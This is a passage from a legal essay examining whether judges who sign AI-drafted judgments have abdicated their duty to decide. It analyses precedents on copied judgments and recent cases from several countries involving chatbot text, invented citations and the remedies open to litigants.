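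McLachlin treated the complaint as a question of fair process, separate from whether the decision was right. The law presumes that a judge is honest and impartial and has done what the judicial oath requires. Neither a lack of originality nor a failure to give credit rebuts that presumption. The losing side must show that the copying would persuade a reasonable, well-informed person that the judge did not consider the evidence and arguments or decide the case independently and impartially.

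The defendants could not show this. The trial judge had rejected some of the family's submissions, discussed several issues himself, stated his final conclusions in his own words and changed the damages. As for appearances, the Court recommended that judges set out both sides' positions and explain their conclusions in their own words, but it added that failing to follow best practice is not enough by itself to overturn a decision.

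The Court then examined the decision itself and cleared four of the five defendants. It found that the trial judge had misunderstood the evidence about one doctor, and had blamed the nurse's slow response although a faster delivery could not have prevented the injury. Only one doctor remained liable, for not adequately explaining the risk of a rupture. The Court thus accepted that the judge had put his mind to the issues, but found most of his liability findings wrong. A litigant who receives a bad AI-drafted judgment could likewise win by proving its errors, without showing who wrote it. This would not help a litigant like Orme if the draft contained no provable error.

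### The presumption and what rebuts it

All three courts began by treating the decision as the judge's own, and none thought copying alone disproved this. They then looked for evidence that the judge had engaged with the case. Only the Canadian court stated the full test of what a reasonable observer would conclude, but the English and American judges looked at much the same evidence.

Courts have good reasons for the presumption. Judges swear to decide cases themselves. Most losing parties would like a second trial, and if an unattributed paragraph were enough to get one, appeals would become arguments about drafting. But the presumption also requires the losing party to prove something about the judge's thinking that only the judge knows.

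In *R. v. Teskey* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial for a man whose judge had given written reasons more than eleven months after convicting him. The majority thought a reasonable person would suspect that the reasons defended the verdict rather than explained how the judge had reached it. The delay was one of several warning signs, and judges may still announce a result and explain it later. A judge who has AI write reasons for a bare result risks the same suspicion, even if the reasons are ready within minutes.

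In the English case *English v Royal Mail* (2008), an employment tribunal reproduced the employer's submissions and ignored the employee's, and its decision could not stand. The Alberta decision *University of Alberta v Chang* (2012) is more instructive about AI because it shows that a judge who copies from both sides must still choose between their arguments. ABlawg (2012), the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, reports that the judgments consisted of excerpts from both parties' written arguments and that the Court of Appeal sent the matters back for a proper decision.

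### One side's argument and a machine's draft

A supporter of draft-first use could argue that these cases settle the matter, because a judge who may sign a judgment that is 94% the work of one side's barrister can surely sign one written by a system with no client. The argument has some force because the courts' main concern about copying was partisanship. An AI draft prepared for the court is not meant to make one side's weak points look strong, as a barrister's writing is, so a reasonable observer has less cause to suspect that the judge favoured one party.

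A judge knows to discount what a barrister writes because the barrister is obviously partisan, but an AI draft has no obvious partisanship to put the judge on guard. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, observes that AI text sounds like a judge and presents facts, evidence and law as a judge would, but challenges the idea that courts can rely on it. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* adds that models trained on past judgments inherit, and sometimes amplify, the biases in those judgments.

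The opposing party has also usually seen a barrister's submissions and had a chance to answer them. Suppose Hale's barrister wrote in closing that Orme could have covered the barn with a tarpaulin. Orme could reply that the wind would have torn it off. If the judge copied the barrister's sentence, the judgment would at least contain a point that Orme had a chance to answer. But if a model added the same point to a draft that only the judge saw, Orme would have no chance to answer it before losing.

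In *Re L (A Child)* (2014), an English family case, Mrs Justice Pauffley found it difficult to regard magistrates as independent when they had simply adopted the local authority's analysis. She said it was fundamental that a party sends nothing to the judge without copying it to the other parties at the same time. A language model is not a party, and litigants do not normally see a judge's own early drafts or a clerk's memorandum. A model's draft is most comparable to a party's private submission when it proposes the outcome or adds a fact or argument that neither side raised. In those cases, a draft the parties have not seen resembles the prosecutors' draft in *Jefferson* more than the lawyer's draft in *Anderson*, which the city had answered.

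The supporter's argument is also weaker than it seems, because a judge can fall well short of the duty to decide personally without giving the losing party a ground of appeal. An appeal court decides whether to disturb a judgment, and in *Crinion* the court let the judgment stand but told judges never to write another like it.

### Evidence that a model can now supply

The appeal courts relied on traces of the judge's own work. Bennett Jones' *SCC Greenlights Judicial Borrowing* (2013) identifies original paragraphs, findings against the family and edits to the copied text as signs of independent thought in *Cojocaru*. The findings against the family were useful evidence because its lawyers would hardly have written them against their own client, so the judge most likely did.

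A model can produce all of them without any intention to deceive. It has learned from judgments that answer the loser's arguments and give the winner less than they claimed. Its draft in Hale's favour might reject her weakest point, treat Orme's evidence respectfully and cut the £6,400 to £6,100 because some of the hay was already spoiled. The judge might have read none of it. By the standards that saved the judgment in *Cojocaru*, the draft would look more independent than that judgment, because little of its wording would match either side's submissions.

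| Evidence | If the judge used one side's submissions | If the judge used a machine draft |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Suggests that the judge rewrote the source | Very weak, because the model's wording is new anyway |
| Answers to the loser's main points | Fairly strong, especially if the source ignored them | Weak, because a model can write them unprompted |
| Findings against the winner, or lower damages | Strong, because the winner had no reason to write them | Weak, unless the judge can be shown to have added them |
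| Essential findings recorded before the draft | Strong, as in *Anderson* | Strong, if the judge had not already seen an AI recommendation |
| The loser's chance to answer the draft | Good evidence of a fair process | Equally good, but only if the court shows the draft to both sides |
| A central argument left unanswered, or an invented witness | Evidence that the judge did not engage with the case | Equally good evidence of the same failure |

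The part of the old approach in the last row needs the least adjustment. A judgment that describes a witness who never testified suggests that nobody checked it against the file, whoever wrote it. Courts have begun to rule on AI-assisted judgments with errors of this kind. But an appeal court can no longer infer much about the judge from the absence of such errors, which will become rarer as models improve.

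The reasonable-observer test also still applies, because under *Cojocaru* the observer knows the relevant circumstances and does not judge by the text alone. Suppose the court's computer records show that a model delivered a 30-page draft in Hale's case at 4.10 pm, and that the judge signed it unchanged at 4.16 without ever having opened the evidence file. Suppose also that the judge had not heard the witnesses, because a colleague had conducted the trial and then fallen ill. However good the draft was, a reasonable person who knew all this would conclude that the judge had not put his or her mind to the issues.

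Orme would probably never find out. The Crinions could compare the judgment with submissions they already had, and the file properties confirmed where it came from. A private AI draft leaves the losing party with nothing to compare the judgment with, so Sedley's point that technology makes copying easy to prove no longer holds. The presumption was reasonable when a suspicious litigant had some way to rebut it, but it becomes almost impossible to rebut if only the court holds the draft, the instructions and the times, and nobody may question the judge.

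The judge's memorandum in *Anderson* offers a partial remedy. He had put his essential findings in writing before the winner's lawyer drafted anything, so the Supreme Court had evidence of his thinking independent of the finished text. With a machine draft, a dated note of the judge's answers would similarly show an appeal court which findings the judge had made before the model wrote the judgment, though it could not prove that the judge had thought hard about them.

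## How courts have ruled on judgments that show signs of AI

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court upheld a judgment that quoted ChatGPT at length, mainly because the judge had reached his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. The Court had no dated note of his reasons and relied on his own account and the order in which he had set out his argument.

### Four questions to ChatGPT

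A mother living in extreme poverty in Cartagena brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, to make a health insurer waive its charges for her autistic son's therapy and pay for his transport. A municipal court ordered the insurer to do both, and the insurer appealed. On 30 January 2023 a circuit judge upheld the order, reasoning that the charges kept the boy from treatment and that the insurer had not shown his mother could pay them.

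The judge then said he would use AI to extend the arguments for the decision he had already adopted. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 four questions and copied them into the judgment with the answers. The questions were whether an autistic child is exempt from these charges, whether courts should grant such claims, whether the charges are a barrier to care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. All four answers supported the mother, though they included a caveat that each case depends on its own facts.

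The Constitutional Court first declined to review the case, then took it after two of its judges and the national ombudsman pressed for a ruling on AI. It wanted to know whether a judge or a machine had decided the case, and whether the reasons were sound or the product of hallucination and bias. It ordered the judge to give a statement, which the American rule against questioning judges would have barred. It also heard from universities, campaign groups and OpenAI, and in March 2024 it consulted ChatGPT to test the judge's questions. It concluded that the tool's answers vary and depend on the context the user supplies.

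The judge said he had used ChatGPT as one more working tool after deciding the case. The Court believed him, partly because in the judgment he had stated his position, identified the constitutional rules and relevant precedent, and resolved the case before mentioning ChatGPT. The Court therefore held that ChatGPT had not replaced him in his judicial role and that his decision was fully valid.

The Court gave great weight to the judge having decided the case before consulting ChatGPT, but its evidence for this was weak, because a judge who had consulted ChatGPT first could have written the judgment in the same order. It would also be odd for a judge who had just granted such a claim to ask whether courts should grant them, unless he wanted reassurance. The Court itself criticized his questions for being aimed at resolving the case. It said judges may not ask a general-purpose tool how to resolve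 a case, only descriptive questions such as what autism is, and that they must check even those answers.

The judge wrote that he would verify ChatGPT's answers, but his judgment repeated its false claim that a 2015 statute, Law 1753, contained the exemption. That law was a national development plan, and the exemption came from other rules. The Court found that he had misused the tool and had not fully met his duties of transparency and responsibility. It also warned that false AI output can make a judgment's reasons false and therefore invalid.

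The mistake did no such damage here because the judge's earlier reasons supported the order without it. Anyone can check this by reading the judgment without the ChatGPT passage. This is a stronger reason to uphold the judgment than the judge's memory of when he decided, but it depends on the rest being his own work. The Court had little reason to doubt that for a judgment from January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, but an appeal court would have more reason to doubt it for a judgment from 2026.

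The case was also fairly easy, since the municipal court had already reached the same result without ChatGPT. The Constitutional Court agreed about the charges, extended the transport order to all the boy's medical appointments, and told the insurer to inform clinics that he did not have to pay. It then set out twelve principles for judges who use AI and gave the judiciary's governing council four months to issue guidance.

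### A chatbot's reply in an Italian judgment

Unlike the Colombian judge, who disclosed his use of a chatbot, a judge in Oristano, Sardinia, revealed it by accident. The judgment, in a civil case, contained the sentence "Perfect. I'll build you the reasoning paragraph in the style of a judgment". The chatbot's reply also described the paragraph it would write as technically solid and consistent with the approach the judge wanted to adopt.

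The Court of Appeal in Cagliari rejected an appeal by the company that lost the case. According to Dire's *Giustizia, 'assolto' l'uso dell'IA in una sentenza*, the appeal judges accepted in a July order that the judge had plainly used generative AI in drafting, but held that this did not prove that the judge had delegated interpretation, evaluation or the decision to the algorithm.

Their test follows Italy's Law 132 of 2025, which came into force that autumn. Domani's *A Palermo arriva il primo caso italiano di un giudice che scrive* quotes Article 15. Where courts use AI, the article reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting rulings. The law does not forbid judges to use AI for wording, so anyone seeking to overturn a judgment under it has to show more than AI's involvement in the text.

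The chatbot's sentence gives some support to each side. It mentions the approach the judge wanted, which suggests that the judge had chosen one, as decide-first drafting requires. But the chatbot was offering to build the reasons, not just tidy up reasons the judge had already written. La Verità's *Giudice usa l'Intelligenza artificiale, il collega lo grazia* quotes a legal website that defends the ruling on the ground that asking a system to express an existing conclusion more clearly differs from asking it who is right. That is true, but if the Oristano judge typed only the result and a general direction, the model may have chosen which facts mattered, and Article 15 reserves the assessment of facts to the judge.

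Reactions in Sardinia divided along this line. L'Unione Sarda's *L'AI indossa la toga* quotes Massimo Orlando, president of the Cagliari appeal court, who compared AI to a fast human assistant whose preparatory work a judge must check. Matteo Pinna, who heads the city's bar association, objected to the judge's use of AI in the reasons, because that is where a judge shows that he or she has understood the case. He thought a judge who delegates the reasons may not notice that they fail. A local prosecutor accepted AI drafts but not AI assessment of evidence, which leaves open how to treat a draft that includes such an assessment.

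TVN24's *Skorzystał ze sztucznej inteligencji. Teraz sprawa trafiła do Sądu Najwyższego* reports that the company's lawyers have taken the case to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, where they plan to argue that the judge made a gross error by pasting part of the conversation into the judgment. TVN24 attributes the original judgment to a justice of the peace, whereas L'Unione Sarda attributes it to the Oristano tribunal. The tribunal is more likely, because appeals from Italian justices of the peace do not normally go to a court of appeal.

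Private litigants in a dispute with the Metropolitan City of Catania asked Italy's Court of Cassation to refer the dangers of AI-drafted judgments to its most senior panel. Studio Cataldi's *Giustizia e algoritmi* reports that the court, in order 27957 of 2026, joined two related appeals and postponed the AI question until after that. The court made no finding that any judge in the case had used AI.

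### What a leftover sentence proves

In February 2026 a tax court in Palermo issued a judgment that also contained leftover text from a chatbot. The text described removing duplications, merging repetitive passages and, according to Open's *«Ho sistemato la parte finale», la svista del giudice nella sentenza* (2026), fixing the final part. Domani reasonably concludes that nobody had properly reread the judgment, and asks how much attention the case itself had received.

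A judge who fails to reread a judgment may still have decided the case carefully. He may have written every reason himself, asked a chatbot to shorten them and pasted in the answer. The Palermo sentence fits that explanation fairly well because it describes editing, but it would also fit a case in which the chatbot had also written the earlier version.

A leftover chatbot sentence is weak evidence that a judge abdicated, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose judges sign 1,000 AI-assisted judgments and have not thought through the issues in 100 of them. Careless judges are more likely to leave a chatbot's sentence in, so suppose 5% of those 100 judgments contain one, compared with 1% of the other 900. Then 14 judgments contain a leftover sentence, and the judge abdicated in only five of them. An appeal court that annulled all 14 would annul nine real decisions and miss 95 of the 100 abdications.

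Giampaolo Di Marco, secretary general of the Italian lawyers' association ANF, made a different complaint about the Cagliari order, telling Dire that it flatly contradicted rulings in which judges had penalised lawyers for using AI in similar circumstances. Some of those rulings concerned more serious errors than a stray sentence. La Verità mentions a court in Siracusa that found lawyers grossly at fault for citing Cassation judgments that AI had invented.

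A closer comparison is an April 2026 judgment from Rovigo, reported in Il Fatto Quotidiano's *E se le future sentenze le scrivesse l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). A lawyer's brief in that case contained a chatbot's offer to continue drafting. The judge said such tools were not forbidden and called for more care in checking what lawyers file. This is about as lenient as the Cagliari ruling. Di Marco's objection is stronger on responsibility. A Lombardy administrative court held in 2025 that lawyers who sign a document are responsible for it, whether they, an assistant or an AI wrote it. A judge's signature should carry at least as much responsibility, but in the Oristano case it mainly protected the judgment from challenge.

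### The conviction annulled in Esquel

In October 2025, the criminal appeal court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a man's conviction because the written judgment contained a line that suggested the use of AI: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". The trial judge had sentenced him to two and a half years in prison earlier that year. The appeal court ordered a new trial before a different judge.

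The appeal judges objected that they could not tell which reasoning came from the judge and which came from the assistant. Argentine law requires the judge appointed to try a criminal case to give reasons for a conviction, and they did not accept that this judge had done so. They also relied on Chubut's court rules, which require human supervision of AI and forbid judges to let it replace their decisions. They referred the matter to the province's highest court to consider the judge's conduct.

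The wording of the two chatbot sentences does not explain why Esquel and Cagliari reached opposite results and, if anything, would support the reverse outcomes. The Argentine chatbot said it had re-edited a section, which suggests that a version already existed, while the Italian one offered to build the reasons. On the text alone, the Oristano judge had probably delegated more.

In the Cagliari and Esquel cases, the appeal courts knew that AI had produced some of the text but not how much of the reasoning, and they differed over which side this uncertainty should count against. In Cagliari, the losing company had to prove that the judge had delegated the decision, and it could not. In Esquel, the conviction had to rest on reasons that were recognisably the judge's, so the uncertainty was enough to overturn it.

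There are good grounds for treating the cases differently. The Argentine defendant faced prison, and the state should be able to show that a judge weighed the evidence against him. The Italian dispute was between private parties, so a retrial would have taken a judgment away from a winner who had done nothing wrong. Italian civil appeal courts can also usually reconsider the facts and the law and substitute their own reasons, which makes faulty reasons at trial less serious, but only if the appeal judges do reconsider the case.

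Neither approach is entirely satisfactory. The Esquel rule can force witnesses to testify twice because a judge who decided the case properly forgot to delete a line, yet it would not catch a judge who let the machine decide and then deleted the line. Under the Cagliari rule, it is hard to see what evidence the company could have produced, since the judge or the chatbot's supplier held the rest of the conversation.

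A court could combine these approaches. If the losing party pointed to a chatbot's words in the reasons, the appeal court could ask for the judge's notes or the instructions given to the machine. If these contained the judge's findings, the judgment would stand. If nobody could produce anything, the appeal court would decide the case again itself or send it to another judge. The losing party would not have to prove what was in the judge's mind, and a chatbot's line left in by mistake would not automatically invalidate a sound decision.

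### Orders that rest on cases nobody can find

False citations are easier to prove than delegation to AI, but courts disagree about what the consequences should be. In the South African case *FJL v TGO* (2026), Judge Opperman found at least eleven false or inaccurate citations in an acting judge's judgment. The order stood, but Opperman referred the acting judge to a professional body. Acting judges in South Africa are usually practising lawyers on temporary appointments, so a professional body can deal with them.

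This approach separates the litigants' case from the judge's conduct. South African appeals are against a court's order, not its reasons, so a badly reasoned judgment can stand if the result is right. It would be unfair to make a party who deserved to win pay for a second hearing because the judge had relied on research invented by AI.

But a court should uphold an order on this basis only if a competent judge has now determined that it is correct. Eleven bad citations are a reason to check the acting judge's findings against the record instead of deferring to them, though the citations do not prove that the judge failed to weigh the evidence.

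Indian courts have disagreed on the same point. In a property dispute in Andhra Pradesh, a junior civil judge rejected objections to a court-appointed commissioner's report, relying on four judgments that did not exist. The judge explained that they had used an AI tool for the first time and that the citations had seemed genuine. The state's High Court upheld the order because it considered the legal principles correct, even though the cases were fake.

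The Supreme Court of India took a much more serious view when the dispute reached it in early 2026. In *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, it said that a decision based on fake judgments is misconduct with legal consequences, not simply an error in decision-making. It called in the government's senior law officers and the Bar Council to consider what those consequences should be.

The High Court was probably right that citing a false case does not make a correct principle wrong. The judgment in T-323 survived on similar grounds, since it did not need the false statute it cited. The Supreme Court's concern is broader. A precedent shows the parties that other judges have considered the point, and the parties can check it. A judge who cites four imaginary precedents has misled the losing party about the strength of the case against them, even if the judge believed the precedents were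 real.

Whether citing false AI-generated cases amounts to abdication depends on how the judge used AI. A judge who worked out the principle and then asked AI for supporting cases has done poor research, while one who asked AI for the answer and accepted it along with the cases has handed over the decision. The false cases look the same in either judgment, so "misconduct" is a useful category because it covers failing to look up an authority, regardless of who did the reasoning.

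### Solar panels and the right to answer

A judge who uses AI openly and cites nothing false can still treat the parties unfairly. In June 2024 the Gelderland District Court in the Netherlands decided a dispute between neighbours over building work that shaded one neighbour's roof. To value the lost solar power, the judge needed the panels' lifespan and the price of electricity. According to the judgment, the judge estimated, partly with ChatGPT's help, that panels from 2009 last 25 to 30 years, and also used ChatGPT for an average electricity price of €0.30 per kilowatt-hour.

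Both figures are plausible, but they affect the award. Suppose the shade reduced the output of the neighbour's panels by 500 kilowatt-hours a year from 2024 (an invented figure). If the panels last 25 years, they have ten left, and the loss at €0.30 per kilowatt-hour is €1,500. If they last 30 years, it is €2,250. At €0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the losses would be €1,000 and €1,500. A neighbour who had seen the figures in advance might have produced the manufacturer's guarantee or an electricity contract.

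Dutch civil judges may not add facts of their own, but they may use common knowledge without proof. It is common knowledge that solar panels wear out. It is much less clear that the lifespan of a particular generation of panels is common knowledge, and a chatbot's answer does not make it so. Dutch judges must also let both sides comment on the material they base their decision on.

European human-rights law takes the same position, even when the material comes from a neutral source. In *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), a cantonal court had sent Switzerland's highest court a page of comments on an appeal without showing them to the appellant. The European Court of Human Rights held that this was unfair. It did not require him to prove that the comments had changed the result, because litigants must be able to trust that they have had their say on every document in the file.

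The case applies only by analogy, because it concerned a document sent in by another court. But its reasoning applies well to chatbot answers. A party cannot correct a figure that first appears in the final judgment, and an appeal over a few hundred euros would cost more than it could recover. The Gelderland judge could have avoided the problem by raising the two figures at the hearing or by sending them to both neighbours with a week to respond.

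Whether this right applies depends on what the AI contributes. If the neighbours had agreed on the price and the judge had used ChatGPT to explain the calculation in simpler Dutch, neither neighbour would have had anything to answer. If the judge had taken the price from a newspaper, the objection would have been just as strong. This complaint is also much easier for the losing party to prove than abdication, because they need only show that the judgment relies on a fact missing from the case file, not what the judge was thinking.

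### Why the litigant cannot sue the judge

In the Nevada case *Phillips v. Parlade* (2026), a litigant tried to hold a judge personally liable, alleging that the judge had relied entirely on AI. The court held that even total reliance on AI would not remove the judge's immunity from suit. It did not find that the allegation was true, so the ruling is not evidence that the judge let AI decide the case.

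American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even when they act badly. The Supreme Court made two exceptions, for acts that are not judicial and for cases in which the judge had no jurisdiction at all. In the notorious case of *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to have her fifteen-year-old daughter sterilised. There was no hearing, and the girl had no lawyer and was told that she was having her appendix out. The Court held that the judge was immune because approving petitions is something judges do and no law had clearly denied him jurisdiction over this one.

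Under *Stump*, whether an act is judicial depends on the kind of act, not on how much thought went into it. Signing an order in a pending case is a judicial act even if the judge never opened the file. A claimant might argue that a judge who lets AI decide has not performed a judicial act, an idea close to the definition of abdication, but that argument fails under this test.

Without immunity, many losing parties would sue, and judges would have a personal interest in pleasing whichever side was more likely to sue. A judge accused of relying too much on AI would also have to testify about how they reached their decision, which courts have long refused to allow. Immunity is therefore defensible here, provided litigants have another way to complain. It protects the judge from paying damages but does not make the judgment valid.

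### The remedies that remain

Studio Cataldi argues that Italy needs no new ground of appeal for AI because existing remedies cover the harm AI can do. Court decisions so far mostly fit that view. The table combines the Italian remedies with those from other countries, and no country offers all of them in this form.

| Remedy | What the litigant has to show | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the judge to correct or withdraw the judgment | A visible error, such as an invented quotation | A quick correction, as with the Neals and Wingate orders, but usually from the same judge |
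| Appeal on the facts or the law | The decision was wrong | A different result, without any need to prove AI use |
| Challenge to the reasons | The reasons are missing, or do not explain how the judge reached the result | Annulment, and sometimes a new judge |
| Complaint of unfair procedure | The judge relied on something the party could not answer | A new hearing or a fresh decision |
| Reopening the case for a factual mistake | In Italy, for example, the judgment relies on a document that nobody filed | Cancellation and a new decision |
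| Disciplinary complaint | The judge broke a rule of conduct | A sanction or training, but no change to the order |
| Claim against the state | The conditions of Italy's law on judges' civil liability | Money |

Disciplinary outcomes are uncertain even where the rules on AI are clear. According to Open, Italy's judicial council has said that AI must not replace the judge but has not set a specific penalty for misusing it. Disciplinary proceedings can still examine how a judge worked, which an appeal court has no reason to do if it reaches the same result.

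Under Italian law, a judgment is defective if it contains "apparent reasoning", meaning paragraphs that look like reasons but do not let a reader follow how the judge decided the case. Studio Cataldi points out that this applies whether a standard form, an assistant or an algorithm produced them. A draft that said only that Orme's evidence was "unconvincing in light of all the circumstances" would probably be open to challenge.

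Studio Cataldi overstates the point, though, when it claims that distorted uses of AI inevitably show in the text. Neither of the two machine-written paragraphs in Hale's case has such a defect. Existing remedies work reasonably well against bad AI judgments, but they work poorly when the judgment is good and no judge thought about it.

### Proving abdication from a clean text

Suppose Orme receives a fluent judgment with accurate citations and no stray sentence, and suspects that the judge never considered his case. AI-detection software would help him little. Such programs mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa, and OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because it was not accurate enough. Even a perfect detector would only show that AI had written the words, and the company in the Cagliari case was not helped by the judges' accepting that.

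Orme also could not prove much by asking a chatbot for a judgment on the same papers. The Corte Constitucional found that a chatbot's answers change with the context, and Orme does not know what the judge typed. If he got a similar judgment, the judge could fairly say that judgments based on the same file often agree.

A comparison works better when the judge has copied something public, but Orme has no such source to compare. In a consumer-credit case from Patti, in Sicily, the losing party compared the judgment with an article from a specialist website and found whole passages that matched, down to the punctuation. The judgment also repeated the article's number and date for a Venice appeal decision, which he said were wrong. NT+ Diritto's *Copia-incolla in sentenza* calls such an inherited error the copyist's involuntary signature. No AI was involved. He had asked the appeal court only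 to suspend the judgment, and it did not decide whether he was right.

Orme's best evidence would come from the hearing. If the judge told the lawyers that the weather did not matter and then decided the case on it, the recording would show a change that needs explaining. Judges can properly change their minds, so this would only raise a question. A judgment containing a fact that neither side mentioned would raise a more serious question. If it said that roofers in that county normally stop work in August, and no witness had said so, Orme could complain about the unfairness without mentioning AI.

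Timing might also help, but speed alone is ambiguous. A judge who issues twelve long judgments the day after a trial has either worked very fast or had them ready, and a judge can think about a case for weeks and then dictate the result in an afternoon. Records showing that the judge never opened the evidence would remove the ambiguity and count under the reasonable-observer test, but Orme would need a reason to ask for them.

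Courts could set that threshold fairly low. A leftover sentence, a false citation or an unexplained new fact should be enough for an appeal judge to inspect the drafts and instructions without disclosing them to the parties. This would protect confidential deliberation and discourage speculative appeals, and if the judge who wrote the judgment had kept a dated note of his or her findings, he or she would have little to fear from the inspection. It would not help Orme if he could find no such sign in the text or the recording.

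In cases like that, a court would have to investigate without waiting for a complaint. It could audit a random sample of AI-assisted judgments each year, checking whether the judge had opened the main evidence and recorded any findings before the draft appeared. An audit could detect a judge who regularly signs drafts without reading them, which a single appeal is unlikely to do. But it would probably come too late for most people whose cases that judge had decided, since appeals must usually be filed within weeks.

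## How litigants and the public see it, and what judges should disclose

Some judges decide a case themselves but sign a judgment that looks as though nobody decided it, for instance because it still contains a chatbot's reply. These judges have not abdicated, but a losing party like Orme could reasonably think they had.

In *R v Sussex Justices* (1924), an English court treated the appearance of unfairness as a wrong in itself. Magistrates had convicted a motorcyclist of dangerous driving after considering the case in private with their clerk in the room. The clerk's law firm was acting against the motorcyclist in a damages claim over the same accident. The High Court accepted that the clerk had said nothing about the case but still quashed the conviction, because justice must "be seen to be done".

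A losing party has to pay money or go to prison because of a decision by a judge whose thinking he cannot inspect. If he believes the judge never considered his case, he has little reason to accept the result except that the court can enforce it. Even if he is wrong about the judge, he may waste money on an appeal or tell other people that going to court is pointless.

Courts apply the *Sussex Justices* rule mainly to judges who seem biased. The clerk in that case worked for a firm whose client had a stake in the result, whereas an AI system prepared for the court has no client. In *Crinion*, the Court of Appeal let a copied judgment stand even though it looked very bad. So an appeal will often fail to repair the harm done by a judgment that merely looks machine-made.

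### A late judgment with serious mistakes

Mr Justice Sweeting, a High Court judge in England, heard a case in July 2024 and handed down his final judgment about eleven months later. The lawyers had seen a draft in June 2025, and one of them complained that its inaccuracies were serious enough to suggest he had produced it irregularly, such as by using AI.

The Judicial Conduct Investigations Office (2026), which handles complaints about judges, published the outcome in April. Sweeting accepted that he had made serious drafting errors, but said he had made them under pressure, without using AI. The investigating judge found "no evidence" of AI use and treated the errors as part of a general lack of diligence, not as separate misconduct. Sweeting received a formal warning for this delay and for another of about eight months.

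Legal Futures' *Formal warning for High Court judge over judgment delays* reported that the judge had been "cleared of using AI". That is a fair summary, though finding no evidence that he used AI is slightly weaker than proving he did not. An investigator can seldom report more unless the court keeps records of how its judges work. The published statement does not describe what the investigating judge examined.

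Before 2022, lawyers who received such a draft would probably have blamed haste or a fading memory of the hearing. Now they also suspect AI. Judges who use AI secretly and carelessly therefore harm colleagues who don't use it, because readers cannot tell their judgments apart. The suspicion can also distract from the more useful question of whether the judge reconsidered the evidence properly. The parties need to know this whether or not he used AI, because a judge who writes up a case after eleven months may have forgotten much of the evidence.

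### The false quotations in the Peggie judgment

In December 2025 an employment tribunal in Scotland issued a 312-page judgment in a case brought by Sandie Peggie, a nurse. Her employer, NHS Fife, had suspended her after she complained about sharing a changing room with a transgender doctor, Beth Upton. The tribunal upheld her harassment claims against NHS Fife and dismissed her other claims.

The judgment contained a false quotation attributed to an earlier appeal decision in a case brought by Maya Forstater. STV News' *Amended version of Sandie Peggie tribunal decision released* reported that the quotation emphasised that the Equality Act does not create "a hierarchy of protected characteristics". Protected characteristics are the traits on which the Act forbids discrimination, such as sex, belief and gender reassignment. Forstater said she knew the decision "inside out" and that the words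 were not in it, according to Scottish Legal News' *Judicial Office refuses to answer questions over fabricated quotes in Peggie judgment*.

Employment Judge Sandy Kemp replaced the paragraph three days after the tribunal sent out the judgment. The new version, in Employment Tribunals (Scotland)'s *Peggie v Fife Health Board and another Certificate of Correction* (2025), quotes a genuine passage from the Forstater decision. That passage warns that people with gender-critical beliefs remain subject to the law on discrimination and harassment, and that a tribunal must judge each situation separately. The new paragraph states that the passage supports the same conclusion about a hierarchy.

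The conclusion may well be correct, but the real quotation supports it only by inference, whereas the false one stated it outright. A reader who sees a judge change the authority in three days and keep the conclusion may suspect that the authority never mattered. Kemp made the change under a rule for clerical mistakes, and the appeal deadline still ran from the original date.

He made eleven more corrections on 23 December, according to Baker McKenzie's *Single sex facilities in the workplace* (2026). Tess White, a Conservative member of the Scottish Parliament, told The Independent there were serious questions about how the judgment came to contain so many mistakes. Ewan Kennedy, a retired lawyer who once chaired tribunals part-time, made a formal complaint. He argued that some of the corrections were far from clerical, including one that replaced a word with its opposite.

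The Judicial Office at first declined to explain the quotations. Scottish Legal News' *Judge Kemp denies use of AI in Peggie judgment* quotes a later reply sent on behalf of the tribunals' president. The official who replied had made enquiries and was satisfied that Kemp had not used generative AI to draft the judgment. The false quotations, from Forstater's case and another known as Ashers, came from his correspondence with "a judicial colleague". Kemp accepted that he was ultimately responsible for the text.

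This reply rejects the allegation against Kemp, but the quoted passages do not explain how the false words got into the correspondence. The colleague might have misremembered them, copied them from someone's notes or taken them from a chatbot. Readers who already distrusted the judgment could therefore believe the entire denial and still keep their suspicions about AI.

The case, which Peggie is appealing, also shows how hard it is to measure damage to public trust. Scottish Legal News reported in *Overwhelming support for investigation into judge over anomalies in Peggie ruling* that 945 of 1,000 respondents to its reader poll wanted the judge investigated. People who choose to answer such a poll tend to have strong opinions, and the case had divided the country long before anyone mentioned AI. The poll is evidence that many interested readers were angry, but it doesn't measure how many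 people in Scotland trust their tribunals less.

### Briggs and the "democratic question"

Lord Briggs, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, thinks the public should decide how far machines may judge. He made this argument most fully in a speech at Oxford in May (Briggs 2026, in *AI and Civil Justice*).

Briggs's argument starts with litigants. A person with no lawyer can now describe a grievance to a chatbot and get a claim good enough to start a case, for little more than the court fee. Briggs expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims as a result. A chatbot drafts a claim in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer to read it. He doubts that taxpayers will fund many more civil judges when the criminal courts have a worse backlog.

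AI can help with summaries, research and spelling, but Briggs thinks this will not save nearly enough time, so courts will come under pressure to let machines decide cases. He calls this a democratic question because it depends on whom the public wants as judge and how much it will pay for a human one. He guesses that most people would accept a robot's decision about a second-hand kettle, but not one that could take away their liberty, home, children or solvency.

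Briggs then considers a less obvious situation. AI systems may soon be able to plan the work on a case, reach a decision and write a first draft. He asks whether litigants would still be getting the human judge they expect if the judge merely approved the plan and reviewed the draft. He does not answer directly, but says courts must be completely transparent about how far AI is assisting or replacing judges.

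The answer is probably no, unless the judge does much more than approve. People who expect a human judge presumably expect someone to consider their arguments, not just to check that somebody else's answer is presentable. In Hale's case, they would expect the judge to have a view on what "no rush" meant. A judge who formed that view while reviewing the draft could meet that expectation, but Orme could not tell from the signature alone whether this had happened.

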